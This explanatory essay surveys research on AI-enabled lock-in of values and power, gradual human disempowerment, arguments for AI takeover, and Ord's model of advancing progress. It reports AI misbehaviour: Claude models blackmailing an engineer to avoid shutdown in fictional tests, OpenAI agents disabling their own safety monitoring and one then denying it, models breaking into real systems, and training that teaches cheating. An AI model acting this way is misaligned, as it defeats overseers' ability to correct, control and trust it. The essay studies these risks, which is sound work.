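Human opponents would be a greater danger. In principle, the institution could assign an AI to watch each person all day. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain. At that price, watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. A hundredfold fall in price would cut this to about $7 trillion. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so that would take one to three decades.

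Less surveillance might be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons that could destroy it, building a rival power, or escaping into space to found one. Ordinary people could no longer weaken it by going on strike, because it would not need their work.

Finnveden and his colleagues are least sure about cyberattacks, since one attack might disable all of a highly centralised world at once. They also make an exception for alien civilisations, which could be as strong as the institution when the two first meet.

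### More ways to make power last

William MacAskill adds several mechanisms in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks past instability is weaker evidence about the future than it seems, because history could settle as a roulette ball does, moving unpredictably for a while and then stopping in one slot.

Immortality would remove the problem of succession. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the government, the police and the army with copies of himself. Longer biological lives could also keep the same people in power, and would give them a selfish reason to make it last, since they would live to benefit from it.

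Rulers could also design their successors. Most future minds will probably be artificial, and their makers will choose what those minds want. A dictator who could create citizens who all sincerely support the regime would have no need to spy on them. Designing the next generation could entrench values even without a dictator. If moral progress depends partly on young people growing up with different views from their parents, a society that designed its children to agree with it would lose that source of change.

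People might even redesign themselves. A believer could make their faith immune to evidence, or make themselves want to obey a particular teacher and to go on wanting to. Once someone has such a preference, they have no reason to remove it. Communities might expect members to prove their loyalty this way.

Technological maturity would end the upheavals that follow new inventions, because almost nothing important would be left to invent. A global concentration of power would remove pressure from rivals. MacAskill thinks it would also make moral progress less likely, because a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument, and the people who fight their way to absolute power are probably crueller than average.

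Power could become permanent without a dominant institution. If defending a star system is much easier than conquering one, its first owners could keep it indefinitely, so the way star systems are first allocated would have lasting effects. Under first come, first served, the groups that are strongest when settlement begins would keep their advantage, while an auction would favour the richest. MacAskill estimates that the energy the Sun emits in minutes or hours would be enough to launch small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies, so the allocation might happen soon after an intelligence explosion.

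This route doesn't require anyone to want permanence, but it depends on how weapons will work at technological maturity, which nobody knows. Castles and trenches also gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways around them.

### Extending power one step at a time

A government that expects to stay in power for 10 years could use that time to make another 20 years likely, then use those 20 to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

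Whether a regime could last permanently depends on how its risk of failure changes. The table compares a regime that faces a 10% risk at every step with one whose risk starts at 10% and halves with each step.

| Steps completed | Years in power | Chance of survival, risk stays at 10% | Chance of survival, risk halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 30 | 81% | 86% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% |
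| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 17 | 1.3 million | 17% | 81% |
| 27 | 1.3 billion | 6% | 81% |

With a constant 10% risk per step, the regime is certain to collapse eventually, but it has a 17% chance of lasting more than a million years. If the risk instead halves with each step, the chance of survival levels off at about 81%.

Both columns require larger falls in yearly risk than they appear to, because each step lasts twice as long as the one before. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year. If the yearly risk stayed at 1%, the regime's chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about 0.004%. To keep the risk at 10% per step, the regime must halve its yearly risk each time. To halve the risk per step, it must cut its yearly risk to a quarter each time, reaching about 1 in 430 billion by the 17th step.

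For comparison, Toby Ord puts the risk that a natural disaster permanently ends human civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 a century, or one in a million a year. Machines might be much hardier than people, but nothing in the argument shows that any institution could become several hundred thousand times safer than that from every kind of threat, including its own mistakes. If the yearly risk stopped falling at one in a million, the regime would eventually end, but it would last a million years on average, more than a hundred times as long as writing has existed.

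Leaders could have ordinary reasons to take the first steps toward making institutions permanent. If AGI greatly speeds up research and politics, one year might bring as many wars and changes of power as a generation does now. Leaders who only wanted to stay alive and in office would have to make the world much more stable. Once they had paid for surveillance and constant checks on AI, they might be able to extend their rule quite cheaply.

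### Do immortal things keep their values?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson replies to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument by pointing out that immortality does not bring stable values or victory over rivals. People change their minds within a lifetime. Software never ages, but its purposes change, and it "consistently rots" as the systems around it change. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely and none has taken over the world.

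This is a good objection to any argument that relies on immortality alone. *AGI and Lock-in* relies more on backups, resets and supervision, which no past firm or city could apply to its staff. But Hanson's point about software is stronger than it first appears. A program that nobody touches still stops being useful when its surroundings change, so to keep its values working as intended, an institution has to control much of the world as well as its own memory. The argument therefore depends more on dominance, which Hanson doubts anyone will achieve. He thinks MacAskill's case requires one AI project to suddenly outgrow everyone else, which he considers unlikely.

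Several countries could also achieve dominance without a sudden takeover, by agreeing on a treaty and building AI to enforce it. MacAskill suggests that they could inspect one another's military and police AI to confirm that it would obey the treaty, if researchers learn to understand such systems well enough. Rival countries already find it hard to count one another's warheads. Finnveden and his colleagues admit that reaching agreement would probably be a much larger obstacle than the cost.

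Hanson also expects any power that controls the Earth to meet alien competitors in about a billion years. That is a fair reason to avoid the word "forever", but people could still suffer under a bad regime until then.

### Rivals and evolution

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his own case that this century could be the most important in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he argues that technology could remove many past causes of change, including death, new generations, natural disasters and governments' ignorance of what their people are doing. He is less confident that it would end competition between societies, since governments with complete control at home could still attack or threaten one another.

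Competition could make it too expensive to preserve institutions or values. Suppose two powers have economies of equal size, but one spends so much on preserving its values that its economy grows by 2% a year while its rival's grows by 2.1%. The rival's economy will be twice as large in about 700 years. A power that plans to last a million years cannot ignore this difference unless it can stop the rival from growing or make itself impossible to conquer.

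Karnofsky suggests several ways the competition might end. If AI speeds up research enough, a lead of a few months could equal centuries of progress at the old rate, and the leader could become dominant. The major powers could also divide up the galaxy by treaty, or find that settlements in space are too hard to attack.

Another, more technical reply is that if an AI can pursue any final goal with equal skill, powers with different values can all use the same efficient methods, so evolution favours one set of values over another less strongly. But this works only if pursuing those values takes few resources. A society that wants its citizens to have long holidays and large houses has less left for its army than one that doesn't care about these things, whichever AI it uses.

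Competition might not keep the future open. Over a long enough period, it could fill the galaxy with beings that do little except work, expand and fight, and once those traits became dominant, they might be as hard to replace as any dictator's values. Evolution would then have fixed the outcome without anyone choosing it. Karnofsky distinguishes this from a future in which real change continues, and people might have to protect that kind of future deliberately.

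Karnofsky adds that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a society that has not locked anything in can always do so later, while one that wants lock-in could achieve it within a few years. For instance, if the chance of lock-in were 1% each century, there would be a 63% chance of being locked in after 10,000 years, assuming lock-in is never undone. If locked-in societies had a 0.1% chance of opening up again each century, the world would be locked in about 91% of the time in the long run. If that chance were also 1%, the world would be locked in only half the time. The passage of time therefore makes lasting lock-in likely only if lock-in is hard to undo, and the case for that has to come from the other arguments.

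### Would everyone reach the same values anyway?

Perhaps all sufficiently thoughtful institutions would eventually agree. If there are moral truths that any intelligent mind can discover, a society founded by fascists and one founded by liberals might come to behave in much the same way, provided both kept reasoning about morality.

*AGI and Lock-in* concedes that part of its case would fail if serious philosophy made values converge, because institutions that pursued it could not preserve a wide variety of values. The argument would then apply only to institutions that refused to ask certain questions. The three researchers hope that such institutions would be rare, but dictators have often banned inconvenient questions, and they would have a stronger reason to do so if they knew that pursuing those questions would undermine their rule.

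Convergence wouldn't prevent permanence, either. Free societies would all settle on the same institutions or values and keep them, so early events would matter less. Nobody has good evidence that this would happen. The nearly worldwide rejection of slavery is weak evidence, because countries did not come to reject it independently.

### Making good institutions last

The same methods could protect institutions that most people value. A group of countries could build AI to enforce a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. Forethought gives the example of the American founders, whose liberal ideas have lasted for over 250 years in modified form. If the United States led the development of superintelligence and AI enforced institutions based on those ideas, the founders could influence the very distant future.

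Moral views have changed over time, which is a strong reason not to preserve institutions or values in too much detail. An AI that enforced the British Empire's laws as they stood in 1750 would still be enforcing slavery today. People today are probably making moral mistakes too, though they would disagree about which ones.

Protecting a way of making decisions, such as voting, would be safer than protecting a list of answers. But a right to vote means little if the government can design the voters, so the protection would also have to cover how new minds are created and who may influence what they want.

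MacAskill wants to keep many values alive until people have had time to reflect, and accepts that this requires making some institutions permanent to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson thinks this is dangerous because a central power strong enough to stop nations from competing, or to protect centuries of calm debate, would also be strong enough to end the debate and impose its own view. Several institutions that could block one another might reduce this danger, but they would find it harder to act quickly against a threat.

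### Can people instil values in AI today?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that training can shape how an AI behaves in unfamiliar situations. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, retrained older models in several ways and measured how often the models still misbehaved. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 did so, on average, across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

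| Training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None of the methods below | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples, with good reasons for the behaviour | About 3% |
| A much larger set of examples with reasons | About 1% |
| Advising people about their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice had little in common with the tests, but it worked as well as about 28 times as much material that closely resembled them. This suggests that the model had learned something more general than how to pass the tests. By contrast, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in very different situations more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

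Developers can also deliberately train different values into AI models. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same final training. The models adopted different values, which supports the claim that AI could preserve many kinds of values, good and bad.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is less encouraging. It reports that training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI had effects that tended to disappear once the model learned to reason, and did not carry over to realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of their documents lasted through further training. The two studies used different models and documents, so both results may be right, but someone who wanted to keep an AI's values fixed for a million years would need to know why they differ.

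AI systems have also misbehaved outside fictional dilemmas. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for Anthropic's interpretability team, mentions cyberattacks by Claude and other AI systems on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up actions that were not allowed. Training has therefore not removed unwanted behaviour, though these incidents do not show how well any particular method generalises.

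If each copy of an AI fails at random 1% of the time, an institution can outvote the failures by running a few extra copies. But copies of one model are likely to fail in the same situations because they are the same program, and voting can't correct a failure that every copy shares. The average failure rate in a test doesn't distinguish random failures from shared ones.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test an AI in every situation. It also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so testing is useful even though models increasingly recognise tests. But this testing falls well short of what *AGI and Lock-in* describes.

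Reading an AI's internal workings could eventually help. Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* discusses work by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who estimates that about 90% of the basic units in one language model have a single main job. Mowshowitz considers this important progress but doesn't think it means researchers will soon understand whole models. However, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a human supervisor to read.

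Optimists have reasonable grounds to expect improvement. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks that models learn to understand human values from human writing, and that researchers can fail many times and learn from each failure. Paul Christiano is much more pessimistic. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) say that current training produces models that seek high scores, and that punishing them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

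Learning from failure works only while people can still retrain the AI. Once an institution gives its AI permanent control and stops anyone from changing it, the next mistake may be permanent. An institution could wait for much better evidence before doing so, but its leaders might fear losing power in the meantime.

### What happens if the attempt fails?

Lasting lock-in could happen even if people cannot make AI follow the values they choose. If they keep building powerful AI and giving it more to do, the likelier result is that AI with unintended aims ends up in control. The future would stay open if everyone instead left powerful AI unbuilt or kept it out of important positions.

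A superintelligent AI could make its own aims permanent, using backups, resets and surveillance as effectively as a human government could. It would only need to preserve the values it already had, whereas a government would have to instill its values in machines and might get them wrong. For example, a government trying to preserve democracy might end up with machines that keep holding elections but ignore the results.

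The AI's aims might also keep changing, so that no set of values became permanent. People could still be unable to regain control, because a change in the AI's aims would not by itself give them the power to replace it. Lasting human control requires that people either succeed at alignment or keep enough power to switch the AI off.

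## Could humans lose control permanently without anyone intending it?

People could lose the power to switch AI off even if no AI seized that power and no ruler planned to take it. Companies, governments and individuals might each hand a little more work to AI because it was cheaper or better, until people had little influence over how society ran. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this loss of influence could become permanent.

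The argument starts from the idea that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. People influence these systems directly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but also in less obvious, indirect ways. A company that mistreats its staff may lose them, a government that ruins its taxpayers runs short of money, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI can replace the staff, the taxpayers and the soldiers, these indirect pressures weaken, even if everyone keeps the right to vote.

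The argument requires AI, hostile or not, that can replace people in most roles, and enough competition that anyone who refuses to use it falls behind.

### Economy, state and culture

People influence the economy as workers and as customers. Most households live mainly on wages, and their spending determines much of what companies produce. If AI took over most work, wages would shrink as a share of income, and companies would produce more for shareholders, governments and one another. Employees also make decisions inside companies, such as when an engineer refuses to approve an unsafe bridge. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over such decisions too, because a company that waits for a person's approval will be slower than its rivals.

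People could get richer while controlling a shrinking share of the world's resources, which is called relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to meet basic needs. That could happen even if their incomes didn't fall. For example, if data centres could pay fifty times as much for land as farmers, food would become more expensive.

States need people to pay taxes, run offices and fight. The August 1991 coup attempt in the Soviet Union collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI soldiers might never refuse such an order unless someone had designed them to. AI could also draft and apply laws too complicated for anyone to understand, which would make it hard for citizens, or even ministers, to object to anything specific.

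Culture has always needed people to create ideas, believe them and pass them on, so an idea that quickly killed everyone who held it would soon disappear. This limit on harmful ideas weakens if AI writes much of what people read, keeps them company and exchanges ideas with other AI. Harmful ideas could then spread without anyone planning it, because the AI that holds people's attention best gets the most users.

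Today, people can often use one part of society to correct another, for instance by voting for a government that will regulate a harmful industry. AI could weaken this ability without anyone intending to disempower people. Suppose a country's accountants lose their jobs to AI and ask for a tax on it. The AI companies warn that they would move abroad, and the government drops the idea because it now gets half its revenue from them. The accountants then ask their AI assistants whether the tax would have worked, and the assistants repeat the most common view online, which the companies' advertising has helped to shape.

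### A state that lives on AI

The table shows an invented country before and after AI takes over most of its work. Tax rates stay the same, and amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 150 |
| Profits and other income | 400 | 2,850 |
| Tax on wages, at 30% | 180 | 45 |
| Tax on profits and other income, at 20% | 80 | 570 |
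| Total tax revenue | 260 | 615 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 7% |

The government is more than twice as rich as before but hardly depends on its workers. A general strike would once have immediately cut off 69% of its revenue, and most of the rest soon afterwards as factories stopped, but now it would cut off about 7%.

The government also has less reason to help people become productive. Suppose better schools cost $10 billion a year and eventually raise wages by 10%. They used to bring in $18 billion in extra tax, so even a selfish ruler would have paid for them. Now they bring in only $4.5 billion. The government can afford the schools more easily than before, but whether it provides them depends on voters, conscience or fear of revolt.

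### Evidence from oil states

Governments that depend on oil revenue are in a similar position. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews the research and finds strong evidence that oil keeps autocracies in power. Between 1960 and 1979, autocracies with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies. After 1979, those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so. Ross's explanation is that most oil-rich developing countries nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s, which gave rulers much more of the revenue. The political effect of AI would probably also depend on whether the revenue from it went to rulers, private companies or the public.

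Taxation seems to be part of the explanation. Ross describes a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. A treatment based on taxation led people to monitor their officials more closely, but one based on a windfall did not. This supports the idea that people demand more of a government that spends their own money.

Some researchers doubt that oil has this effect. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tracked individual countries over time and found that dependence on oil and minerals did not undermine democracy. Ross replies that a short-term rise in oil income may matter little while many years of high income matter a lot. He adds that the result in their later, published version disappears if the years after 1980 are analyzed separately. Ross is a party to this dispute, but a combined analysis of 29 studies also found that oil harmed democracy.

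The evidence about existing democracies matters more for the countries that lead in AI, but it is mixed. Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few suggest that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions but harms poorer ones. Norway had a stable democracy and a competent civil service long before it found oil, and has kept both. The evidence from oil therefore gives us much stronger reason to expect AI to prolong dictatorships than to end democracies.

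Oil-rich autocracies also differ greatly from one another. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s and later earned a little over $8,000 a person each year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

In 1968 Oman's Sultan Said spent 75% of the budget on defence and 0.8% on education, which he thought would encourage rebellion. By 1970, a revolutionary movement that had begun in the south was threatening the whole country. The sultan's son Qaboos overthrew him with British support and began building schools and clinics within days. Pupil numbers rose from 750 to 10,000 in about six months. Eibl and Hertog also compared countries around the world and found that oil states facing a movement seeking to take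 over the central government later had secondary school enrolment about 15 percentage points higher than oil states without such a threat.

Oman is an encouraging case of a government looking after people it doesn't need for revenue. But Sultan Qaboos did so partly because he feared a revolution, and AI surveillance and weapons could remove that fear. Oil wealth has never made rulers this independent of their people, since even the richest oil states still need them as soldiers, police and officials.

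### When would the loss become permanent?

Thousands of managers buying software could hand control to machines without the uproar that a parliamentary vote to do so would cause. Each purchase might be sensible and easy to cancel. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses game theory to show how such choices can add up to a result that nobody wanted.

Suppose ten law firms use the same AI. A firm loses 3 points by checking the AI's work, and the errors it finds and reports give each of the ten firms 1 point. If all ten check, each gains 10 points and loses 3, for a net gain of 7. But any single firm that stops checking saves 3 points and loses only 1, so all ten stop. After some years, they may have no staff able to start checking again. Hila's work, which is theoretical and not a study of real firms, suggests that professional standards could prevent this. It also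 treats such a state as one that can change when conditions do, so the firms would not necessarily be stuck forever.

Delegation alone does not show that people have lost control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only once people have no realistic means of regaining their influence. A company that lets AI set its prices has not permanently lost control of them if a manager can still overrule the AI.

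An electricity grid illustrates the stages. At first, engineers still know how to run it, and taking it back from AI would mean only higher bills. A generation later, nobody has run it by hand, and switching off the AI would cause months of blackouts and food shortages. People could still switch it off and relearn the work, but no government would accept that much harm. The loss of control would then be practically irreversible, much like the move to farming.

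*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar decline in governments, which lose the experts they would need to challenge AI's decisions. In the paper's simulations, the decline becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions and are not a useful forecast.

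The loss of control would be strictly irreversible if humanity died out. It would also be strictly irreversible if AI ran the weapons, the police and the factories that make its chips, and would defeat anyone who tried to take them back. This second outcome could also happen without anyone intending it. For example, a security system ordered to protect the grid from sabotage might treat engineers who came to disconnect the AI as saboteurs. People might not discover that they had permanently lost control until they tried to regain it.

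### A sudden takeover

Most earlier writing about losing control to AI describes something much faster. Dung (2024), in *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI*, predicts that AI will permanently disempower humanity, perhaps by killing everyone, by 2100. The argument has four premises:

1. It is possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by then.
2. If it is possible, competition will lead someone to build it.
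3. Alignment is hard and many groups may build powerful AI, so some of that AI will have aims its makers did not intend.
4. Disempowering humanity would help such AI to achieve a wide range of aims.

The fourth premise can hold even though few aims have anything to do with power. An AI trying to prove theorems, for example, can prove more of them if it controls more computers and nobody can switch it off. It might therefore seize power without hating people.

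Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that the case for human disempowerment requires showing both that AI could gain vast power and that this would leave humans without power. Claiming that humans would go extinct requires a further argument, because people live all over the world in very different conditions and some might survive even an extreme disaster.

People disagree mainly about how often training produces dangerous aims, and whether AI with such aims could defeat everyone else. In 2022 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps held:

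65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

In "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", Joseph Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to estimate a roughly 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. He set two of the six at 40%. One is the chance that safe AI is much harder to build than AI that seeks power but still looks useful, and the other is the chance that AI's attempts to gain power would end up disempowering nearly everyone. With the other four unchanged, the total would be about 21% if both were 80%, and about 0.3% if both were 10%. Nobody has good enough evidence to rule out either pair of values.

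The gradual and sudden routes can also combine, because an AI that already runs the power grid and the army has much less left to seize. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one of the paper's co-authors says that gradual disempowerment is worrying partly because it makes a takeover more likely.

### Ownership, loyal AI and votes

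If people own the companies that own the AI, they should receive what it earns. A commenter in the same discussion notes that shareholders often know little about what their companies do but still get the profits, and asks how they would lose their purchasing power. This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose influence, but it is less reassuring for most people, since the poorer half of American households owns only about 2.5% of the country's household wealth. The objection also assumes that courts and police would keep protecting owners whose work nobody needs, and that AI would not acquire property of its own. The co-author replied that AI's lack of legal rights was probably the first safeguard that would fail.

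Other commenters doubt that gradual disempowerment could happen if AI reliably does what each user wants. People who disliked the direction of society could ask their AI how to change it, and it might suggest new ways to cooperate. But an AI loyal to one of the ten law firms would correctly advise that firm to stop checking. It could also help all ten firms write and enforce an agreement, so loyal AI makes such problems easier to solve, provided that people ask it to.

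Paul Christiano has argued that people who pay little attention to the distant future would lose some influence over it, but not all. Suppose AI with unintended aims has 1% of the world's resources and uses all of them to gain influence, while people have 99% and use a tenth of theirs that way. The AI would end up with about 9% of the influence, which would be a serious loss for people. This calculation assumes that people can make AI that is just as capable and follows their wishes.

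*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that even if AI were perfectly aligned, the few people who controlled it could use it to dominate everyone else. Many critics of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis consider this more likely than a world in which no human has power, though the two outcomes might feel much the same to someone outside the ruling group.

Voters could also respond. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate legal form for AI agents, predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. If people were going hungry while the economy built ever more data centres, a politician who promised to feed them should win easily. This is probably the best protection in the near future, but it works only if voters can find out what is happening and the government obeys the election result. A government that needs its citizens for money and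 soldiers has strong reasons to obey, and AI would weaken those reasons.

Past automation supports the objectors. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines do far more of the work in US private business than they did in 1950. Over the same period, Black Americans in the South gained an effective right to vote. Popular power can therefore survive a great deal of automation. But people were still needed for the remaining tasks, so this history is weaker evidence about a world in which AI could do those too.

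### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. The feedback loops they describe all make the problem worse, but in real societies people also notice what is happening and push back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI. The next workers to lose their jobs may be highly skilled professionals, who are often better at organising.

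Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over both companies and public debate. A single worldwide decline is therefore less likely than the gradual scenarios suggest. The greatest disruption might come before AI is powerful enough to cause it, because people act on what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a similar break in society caused by the expectation of superintelligence.

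This is a strong objection to any smooth forecast, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers of 1811–12 and made machine-breaking punishable by death, but the machines stayed in use. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make governments even better at suppressing revolts. Jedlička also thinks that people whose income depends on AI might become a powerful group that defends it.

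It would help if some countries kept people in charge and preserved skills that others had lost, as Egyptian and Near Eastern scribes preserved writing while Greece was without it. This would help much less if countries that relied on AI became rich and strong enough to dominate the rest. Resistance is most likely to succeed early, while employers still need many of the protesters.

### Jobs, delegation and misbehaving agents in 2026

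The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in "1m+ missing jobs". White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from employers not hiring rather than from layoffs.

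The report names AI only as a possible cause. The fall began when AI could do far less office work than it can now, so other causes, such as higher interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic, probably explain part of it. The gap is about 1% of all US jobs, an estimate that assumes the old trend would have continued. The figures also don't show that anyone has lost political influence. But one would expect hiring to fall early on if AI were replacing office workers, and the fall could easily go unnoticed because nobody loses a job.

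People are also letting AI make decisions that used to require a professional. "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions" (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a system that can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks only a weekly sample. Oversight clearly shrinks as trust in the system grows. The pilot is still cautious, since the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and Utah has plenty of doctors who could take the work back.

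Some AI agents have acted outside their instructions. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents" (October 2026). A few days later, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring", October 2026). In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests. It concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to hide what they had done.

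These cases show that AI can do serious harm while pursuing an ordinary task, and that it sometimes interferes with the systems meant to monitor it. They do not show how common this behaviour is, because agents carry out an enormous number of tasks and companies can publish only the cases they find. None of the cases shows an AI trying to take lasting control of anything. They are also poor evidence about gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every AI followed its instructions perfectly.

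## Does faster progress change where humanity ends up, or only when it gets there?

Faster progress in AI would bring new medicines and higher incomes sooner, but it could also bring forward a permanent loss of human control. Weighing these benefits against that risk means comparing the entire futures that could follow.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents humanity's long-run trajectory as a curve on a graph. The horizontal axis is time, and the vertical axis is how good things are at each moment, measured, for example, by happiness minus suffering. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, so a future that averages 50 units a year for 1,000 years is worth 50,000 units.

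This works only if value can be added up over time. Some moral views don't allow that, such as the view that what matters is the average well-being of everyone who will ever live. The graph also leaves out rights and any rules that people shouldn't break whatever the benefit. Ord gives a year of happiness the same weight whenever it occurs.

### Four ways to change the curve

An advancement shifts the curve to the left, so humanity reaches every later stage earlier by the same amount of time. A speed-up compresses the curve, so people might achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. A gain raises the curve by the same amount at every moment, as saving a species might. An enhancement raises the curve by the same percentage at every moment. Better moral values could do this if people adopted them before values became fixed.

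Suppose value is 1 a year now and will be 100 a year at the end, and that a burst of progress brings everything forward by one year. Humanity skips a year at today's level, which costs 1. If the end date is fixed, there is now a spare year at the end, worth 100, so the future improves by 99. If the end also comes a year earlier, there is no spare year, and the future is worse by 1. In general:

value added, fixed end date ≈ (final value − present value) × years advanced

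value added, end also moves ≈ −(present value) × years advanced

The second result is surprising because life is better in almost every year until the new end. But people go through the same stages as before, except for one that they skip. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps improving.

The table applies all four changes to two hypothetical futures. In both, annual value rises linearly from 1 to 100 and would stay at 100 for any time remaining after that.

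| Change | 1,000-year future | Million-year future |
|---|---|---|
| One-year advancement, fixed end date | +99 | +99 |
| One-year advancement, end also moves | −1 | −1 |
| 1% speed-up, fixed end date | +490 | +490,000 |
| 1% speed-up, end also moves | −500 | −500,000 |
| Gain of 0.1 a year | +100 | +100,000 |
| 1% enhancement | +505 | +505,000 |

An advancement is worth the same however long the future lasts, while the other changes and preventing extinction matter more in a longer future. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the dangers of the near future, raising that chance to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 1.0125, just as a 1.25% enhancement would. In the million-year future, a one-year advancement is worth as much as improving the chance of survival by about two parts in a million. Ord thinks that advancing all progress by a year might take a year's effort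 from everyone alive, and that the tiny improvement in survival looks much easier.

Many changes that seem permanent only bring forward what someone else would have done later. If one laboratory builds AGI a year before its rivals would have, it brings AGI forward by a year at most. It otherwise changes the long-run future only if its AI differs from theirs in some lasting way.

### What ends civilisation?

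The value of an advancement therefore depends on what ends civilisation. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* lists the Sun burning out, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes among the endings that progress would not bring forward. Faster progress would probably bring forward nuclear war, running out of resources and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence. A permanent loss of control to AI belongs in this second group, since its date depends on AI research. People might survive it, but a lasting fall in the value of their lives matters in the same way as an end to civilisation.

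Historians have good evidence that past progress made people healthier, freer and richer, but this evidence has no bearing on whether progress also brings the end closer. Ord doesn't conclude that progress is bad, and he suggests a way to rescue the case for it. If p is the chance that the end date is fixed, the expected value of a one-year advancement is:

p × final value − present value

If the final years are 100 times as good as the present, a 1% chance that the end date is fixed is enough for faster progress to break even. If they are 10 times as good, the chance has to be 10%.

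This is a good reply, but the formula's final value is the one reached in futures whose end date is fixed. If civilisation dwindles as the last stars go out, its final years could be worse than the present, and a permanent advancement would then be bad even with a fixed end date. The best advancement would last until civilisation reached its peak and then fade.

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) describes four main trajectories. Civilisation could continue in roughly its present form, suffer a catastrophe, change course because of a radical new technology, or expand into space. These can overlap, since a new technology could lead to either catastrophe or expansion. Baum and his colleagues think the present form is unlikely to last into the distant future, partly because of slow astronomical changes.

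If present conditions did last, humanity's final year would be about as good as this one, and bringing progress forward would be worth almost nothing. Expansion into space could make the final years enormously valuable, so bringing progress forward could be worth a great deal if humanity's end date were fixed.

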